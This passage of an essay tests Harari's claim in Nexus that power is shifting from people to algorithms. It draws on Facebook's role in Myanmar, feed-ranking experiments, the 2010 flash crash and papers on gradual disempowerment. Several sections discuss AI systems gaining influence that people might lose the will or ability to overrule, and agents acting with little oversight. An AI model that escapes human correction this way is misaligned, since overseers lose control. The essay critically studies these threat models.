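For the largest experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's parent company during the 2020 US election. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users either to keep their usual feed or to see posts in chronological order for three months. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook. The uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Their political attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not detectably change. In a companion experiment, the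 same team removed reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but again did not detectably change polarisation.

Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The ordinary feed in the comparison therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual.

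Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found larger effects. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that the platform's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to an opposing group, against 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked. This is amplification in the sense Harari's argument requires.

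In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues tested whether such posts change people's attitudes. They used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer of these posts made people warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The effect is small for one person, but the feeds were reordered for only ten days.

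For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to put Republican priorities first, but did not significantly change their hostility to the other party. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect, apparently because they kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them.

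These experiments make it plausible that engagement ranking favours hostile posts and can shift opinions a little, but they don't settle what happened in Myanmar. The participants were Americans with many other sources of news, and the researchers measured survey answers rather than killing. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so they could not show how publishers, monks and army propagandists would change what they wrote if a whole country's ranking changed. In Myanmar, this change in what people wrote may have mattered more than the direct effect on readers, given how quickly clickbait sites replaced newspapers.

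### What a chronological feed would have changed

If Facebook had shown everyone in Myanmar posts in chronological order from 2014 onwards, the stickers could not have pushed hateful posts up the feed, and angry arguments in the comments would not have moved a post higher. If the American results are any guide, people would have spent less time on Facebook and seen less abuse there.

But with a chronological feed, the army would still have kept much of its audience. By the end of 2017 the official page of its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, had over 1.3 million followers, who would still have received his posts. Users could still have shared rumours. A chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post often, which would have suited an operation with hundreds of staff copying the same material across dozens of Pages. The rise in untrustworthy sources in the American experiment suggests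 that the same could have happened in Myanmar. Facebook would also have kept suggesting groups and next videos unless it switched those features off separately.

Some of the most dangerous material spread through direct messages and did not depend on ranking. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and warned Muslims of the reverse. In two towns, mobs then attacked Muslim houses and shops and a mosque. A chronological feed would not have stopped these messages.

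My guess is that it would have somewhat reduced public hostility and might have prevented some local mob attacks. The army's August 2017 campaign would probably have gone ahead anyway. The army had expelled the Rohingya twice before without Facebook, and it had the soldiers, a plan, and a pretext after the insurgents' attacks.

Better evidence may still exist. Facebook preserved data from the accounts and Pages it removed in 2018, and according to an August 2020 update to Warofka's post, the company had begun giving data to the UN investigators. To measure amplification, researchers would need records of who saw each post, how high it appeared in the feed, and whether it arrived through a followed Page, a friend's share, a suggestion or a paid advertisement. They could then reorder the 2016–17 feeds chronologically and calculate how views would have differed. Facebook routinely tests ranking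 changes on some users but not others, and records of any such tests in Myanmar would be even better evidence.

Connecting those views to violence would be harder. The World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a study of an internet outage in Myanmar that combined detailed maps of phone signal, records of conflict and more than 17 million Facebook posts. A similar study of 2016–17 that also used ranking records could test whether places where the algorithms promoted more hatred had more mob violence. It could not show what motivated the generals. To learn that, investigators would need the army's orders and messages, and testimony from the officers who planned the campaign about whether public support affected what they dared to do.

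## Whether power is moving from people to algorithms

Harari bases his claim that power is shifting away from humans for the first time more on a theory of what connects the members of a network than on the Myanmar case. In chapter 2 of *Nexus* he starts with the small bands of early humans and Neanderthals, who cooperated only with individuals they knew. About seventy thousand years ago *Homo sapiens* began to cooperate with strangers who knew the same story, which is how 1.4 billion Catholics can belong to one church. Writing later let people connect through documents as well, such as tax records and title deeds.

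These networks had a person at every link, however large they grew. A Bible cannot pass a verse to another Bible, and a clerk has to read two tax ledgers to draw a conclusion from them. *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, a summary of the book, describes AI as the first technology to form "computer-to-computer chains that bypass human intermediaries". Harari imagines one computer posting a fake news story and a second blocking it. A third takes the blocking as a sign of a political crisis and sells shares, and others sell in response. The market could fall before anyone had read the story. When people no longer handle each step, they lose the chance to notice a mistake or refuse to pass it on, and Harari thinks they also lose power.

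On 6 May 2010, well before Nexus was published, trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, mostly within minutes. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard halted trading in one important futures contract for five seconds, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No person approved the individual steps of the crash, but people had installed the safeguard and reversed the trades.

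In Myanmar, Facebook's software ranked posts that monks wrote and readers shared, and people ran the army's fake Pages. The case can show how much influence software has from one position in a human network, but not what happens when computers deal mainly with one another. An Iranian example in *Nexus*, mentioned in Australian Book Review, comes a little closer because a system there sends automatic warnings that no official reviews. By 2026 AI agents had a social network, Moltbook, which *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) treats as an early glimpse of societies that mix people and machines.

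### Influence and the ability to overrule

"Power" can mean influence, which someone has over an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. It can also mean the ability to overrule another party's choice and keep it reversed. A speechwriter may have great influence over what a president says but be unable to stop the president from crossing out a page.

Facebook's algorithms had influence, since they set the order of posts and probably amplified some of the hatred, but they could not overrule anyone at Facebook. Engineers could change the weights, executives could change the goal, and the company could switch off group suggestions or the whole ranking system.

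In Facebook's *A Conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Yuval Noah Harari* (2019), Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told Harari that Facebook had cut video watching by 50 million hours a day in a single quarter because viral videos were displacing exchanges between people, as quoted by Social Media Today. He accepted that this might hurt the business in the short term. The quarter was the last of 2017, when Rohingya were still fleeing to Bangladesh. Spread over roughly 1.4 billion daily users, the cut comes to about two minutes each. That isn't much, but managers had deliberately reduced engagement within three months.

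Governments could overrule Facebook in turn. Myanmar's army had the site blocked in February 2021, days after its coup, and Facebook banned the army from its platforms later that month. The Rohingya had very little influence, and that was already true before Facebook arrived. In the 2010s, power over what people in Myanmar read moved mainly from local editors and censors to Facebook, a company in California.

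Harari could reply that being able to overrule an algorithm matters little if nobody does it. Managers have to know what a system is doing before they can stop it, and Facebook had hardly any staff who could read Burmese. Kissane argues in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* (2023) that even after repeated warnings, the company didn't do the things that could have made a difference, above all changing the product so that it stopped "amplifying the most charged messages". But anyone who accuses Facebook of neglect is assuming that the people there could have acted.

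### Markets and bureaucracies

Long before computers, people lived under systems that produced outcomes nobody had chosen. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, merchants kept shipping grain to England because English buyers could pay for it, while people in Ireland starved. No merchant decided that Ireland should go hungry. The British government's position was rather like Facebook's, because it could have closed the ports and did not.

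In the *Science* article *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call the usual discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". In a passage reprinted by Pixel Envy, they compare the models to writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know, a government form records only a few facts about a family, and a language model returns a simplified version of the text it learned from. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that it is a "category error" to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

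If they are right, "for the first time in history" is an exaggeration. Harari's own prologue gives them some support. In it, he recalls arguing in *Homo Deus* (2016) that "animals, states and markets are all information networks" that take in data and make decisions. By that account, markets, which are not people, have been making decisions for thousands of years.

Harari's best reply is that markets and bureaucracies consist of people. A merchant could give grain away, and a clerk could lose a file, leak a memo or go on strike. Such acts limited what the system could do. The change, then, is that a system can now keep producing decisions when nobody takes part in it. This claim is narrower than the one in *Nexus* and much easier to defend, though it describes an automated stock market better than Facebook in 2017.

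In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues compared AI with libraries, print and markets. The comparison with libraries and print now looks weaker, because AI agents act as well as summarise, but the comparison with markets has held up better. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers how markets would work if agents carried out long, complex tasks with little human oversight, and warns that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A market of such agents would be both a social technology in Farrell's sense and a chain of computers in Harari's.

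One can also take feeds seriously without calling them agents. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a 2023 argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that machines are changing how culture varies, spreads and gets selected. They argue that recommender systems reshape what people learn from one another. On this account, Facebook's feed in Myanmar would matter because it filtered what people copied.

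### Profit

Fox, the Observer's reviewer, noticed that Harari hardly mentions capitalism. This is a gap in his account of Myanmar. Facebook made a profit of almost $16 billion in 2017. Harari does say that the company wanted engagement, but describing power as passing to software draws attention away from the people who received that money.

Money also explains where Facebook chose to intervene. A 2017 German law threatened platforms with fines of up to €50 million for leaving illegal hate speech online, and Facebook hired 1,200 people to review content in Germany. In April 2018, when most of the Rohingya were already in Bangladesh, Zuckerberg promised the US Congress "dozens" of reviewers for Myanmar. Facebook's software ran with little human oversight in Myanmar largely because neglecting the country cost the company so little.

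Harari has since said more about companies. Mladina's Slovene interview *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* ("When capitalism and humanity part", 2026) introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. Abe (2026) takes its headline from him, *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia les resultan irrelevantes* ("Compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to the big technology companies"). This brings him closer to Fox. It also fits poorly with the claim that power is moving away from people, since these companies have human owners and managers.

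Harari could answer that competition leaves managers little choice, because a platform that gives up engagement may lose users to one that doesn't. That is plausible in America, where Facebook has rivals. But it had almost none in Myanmar, so it could have made its feed less engaging there without much risk.

### Human adaptability

The magazine Reason complains that Harari tends to assume "that countermeasures are never deployed", and adds that people's beliefs are harder to change than he supposes. In an Atlantic review summarised by The Week, the historian Daniel Immerwahr credits Harari with a "taste for provocative simplifications". In lines that Book Marks reprints, Immerwahr finds the vision of an AI catastrophe arresting but questions how much Harari's "wide-angle lens" helps.

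People did adapt after Myanmar. The Carnegie Endowment finds "genuine progress" since 2017 in how social media companies try to prevent atrocities, though gaps persist in their moderation and algorithms. But this progress came only after the mass expulsion and years of warnings, so Harari can accept that people adapt and still argue that they do so too late. Reason's criticism is stronger against his forecasts, which often extend a present trend as if nobody would respond to it.

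### Who takes the blame

In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe how someone can dodge responsibility for bad results by handing a task to a technology, which then keeps others from demanding an explanation. One of their cases is Facebook's automated advertising system, which assembled audiences such as "Jew hater" from users' profiles and offered them to advertisers. They consider this evasion a wrong in itself, in addition to any harm the technology does.

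Harari's language could help a company shift blame to its algorithms. The Tasmanian Times review *'Nexus', by Yuval Noah Harari* grants that hate-mongers wrote the posts but concludes that "it was the algorithm – dumb AI – that caused the slaughter". That sentence leaves out Myanmar's generals and Facebook's executives.

According to *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity*, Facebook defended itself by blaming rogue users rather than software. Harari's description of algorithms as decision-making agents could excuse a company that blames its software, but it undermines Facebook's defence because Facebook built and ran the system that made the decisions.

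Harari blames extremists, engineers and executives as well as the algorithms, but he doesn't work out how much blame each deserves. It is hard to see what the algorithms' share could amount to, since nobody can punish them or make them compensate a refugee. He is more definite about legal liability. According to the blog post *Blue Birds and a Mastodon Talking*, he holds that companies should be liable for what their own algorithms decide to do with people's posts, but not for the posts themselves.

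A legal system could adopt this rule and still call algorithms agents, since courts make employers pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, and employees are agents in the fullest sense. But the rule doesn't require algorithms to be agents. In 2024 a US appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The next year another appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's recommendations had helped to radicalise the gunman who killed nine people at a church in Charleston. Both courts treated recommending content as something the company did, but they disagreed about whether American law protects it, which matters far more to victims than whether software can decide.

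### Losing influence without agents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, reaches a conclusion close to Harari's without assuming that algorithms are agents. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over institutions as AI takes over work and decisions that once needed people. The paper argues that economies and states serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because firms have needed workers and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a motive to keep them healthy and educated.

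If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, each firm and state has a reason to switch to it, because its competitors will. As they switch, they have less reason to look after people. Firms that have grown rich on AI can use their money to influence politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. All of this could happen without any machine wanting power, and even a system as simple as a thermostat could contribute.

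In the Myanmar story, only the newspaper editor's job fits this pattern. Facebook's software took over much of that work, and readers could at least argue with an editor. The soldiers, monks and propagandists were all human, and the army's need for soldiers did not make it gentler. But the treatment of the Rohingya shows what can happen, even without AI, to people whom a state's leaders think they can do without.

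Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a much calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it, and expect many jobs to turn into supervising AI. They favour familiar engineering controls such as audits and fail-safes. The five-second trading halt of 2010 is a good example of such a control. Farrell notes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter) that they don't rule out sweeping social and political effects but offer few specific arguments about what these would be.

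Narayanan and Kapoor also expect business incentives to discourage firms from deploying AI that they cannot control. Myanmar fits this expectation poorly, because the people who suffered were not the people who paid Facebook, and the company prospered. Germany fits it better, because a law there made neglect expensive. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about whether those who can overrule AI systems will keep having reasons to do so, since competition could remove those reasons and laws could create new ones.

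### Harari's statements in 2025 and 2026

The paperback of *Nexus*, which Penguin (2025) dates to 16 September 2025, adds an afterword of about a dozen pages and keeps the prologue's statement that AI is an agent and not a tool. Harari has since repeated that contrast in interviews, but his statements about control have varied.

In July 2026 he told El País that a tool is something "you have full control over", whereas an agent makes decisions. An AI weapon on a drone, for example, could choose which of two buildings to hit. Taken literally, this means that people never have full control over an agent, so power shifts as soon as agents exist. But at a London event on 5 October, he again called AIs agents and then said, "Right now, we are still in control" (edited extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI*, 2026). The two remarks are consistent if he meant in October that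 people can still overrule AI, even though it already influences a great deal. That is a more careful position than the one in *Nexus*, where he argues that power is already shifting away from humans.

Harari has been less consistent about timing. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he told The Economist in an interview that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028. He also expected AIs to take control of the financial system, and agreed with Elon Musk that money would disappear within ten years. Five weeks after that report, when someone in London asked him how much time was left to act, he said that nobody has any idea. He also argued there against a race to superintelligence, but supported using existing AI in medicine and transport.

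An article that Harari published in Taiwan in April 2026 is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment*. According to the summary in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* (林, 2026), he points to how large organisations handle payrolls, contracts and records. An AI that is good at only one such task can gain influence because the organisation's routine work passes through it, and outsiders then find it hard to trace how decisions are made. His other example is the ranking of social media posts. This version of the argument doesn't require the AI to be clever or to do anything dramatic, and it describes Facebook in 2017 better than the claim that algorithms decided to spread hatred.

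In London he also gave a more general reason for alarm, that a less intelligent being has never controlled a more intelligent one: "Chickens don't control humans." This fits badly with chapter 2 of *Nexus*, where he writes that humans rule the world "not because we are so wise" but because they can cooperate flexibly in large numbers, and a lone human genius has little power over anybody. By that theory, the intelligence of any single AI matters less than whether large numbers of AIs can work together without people.
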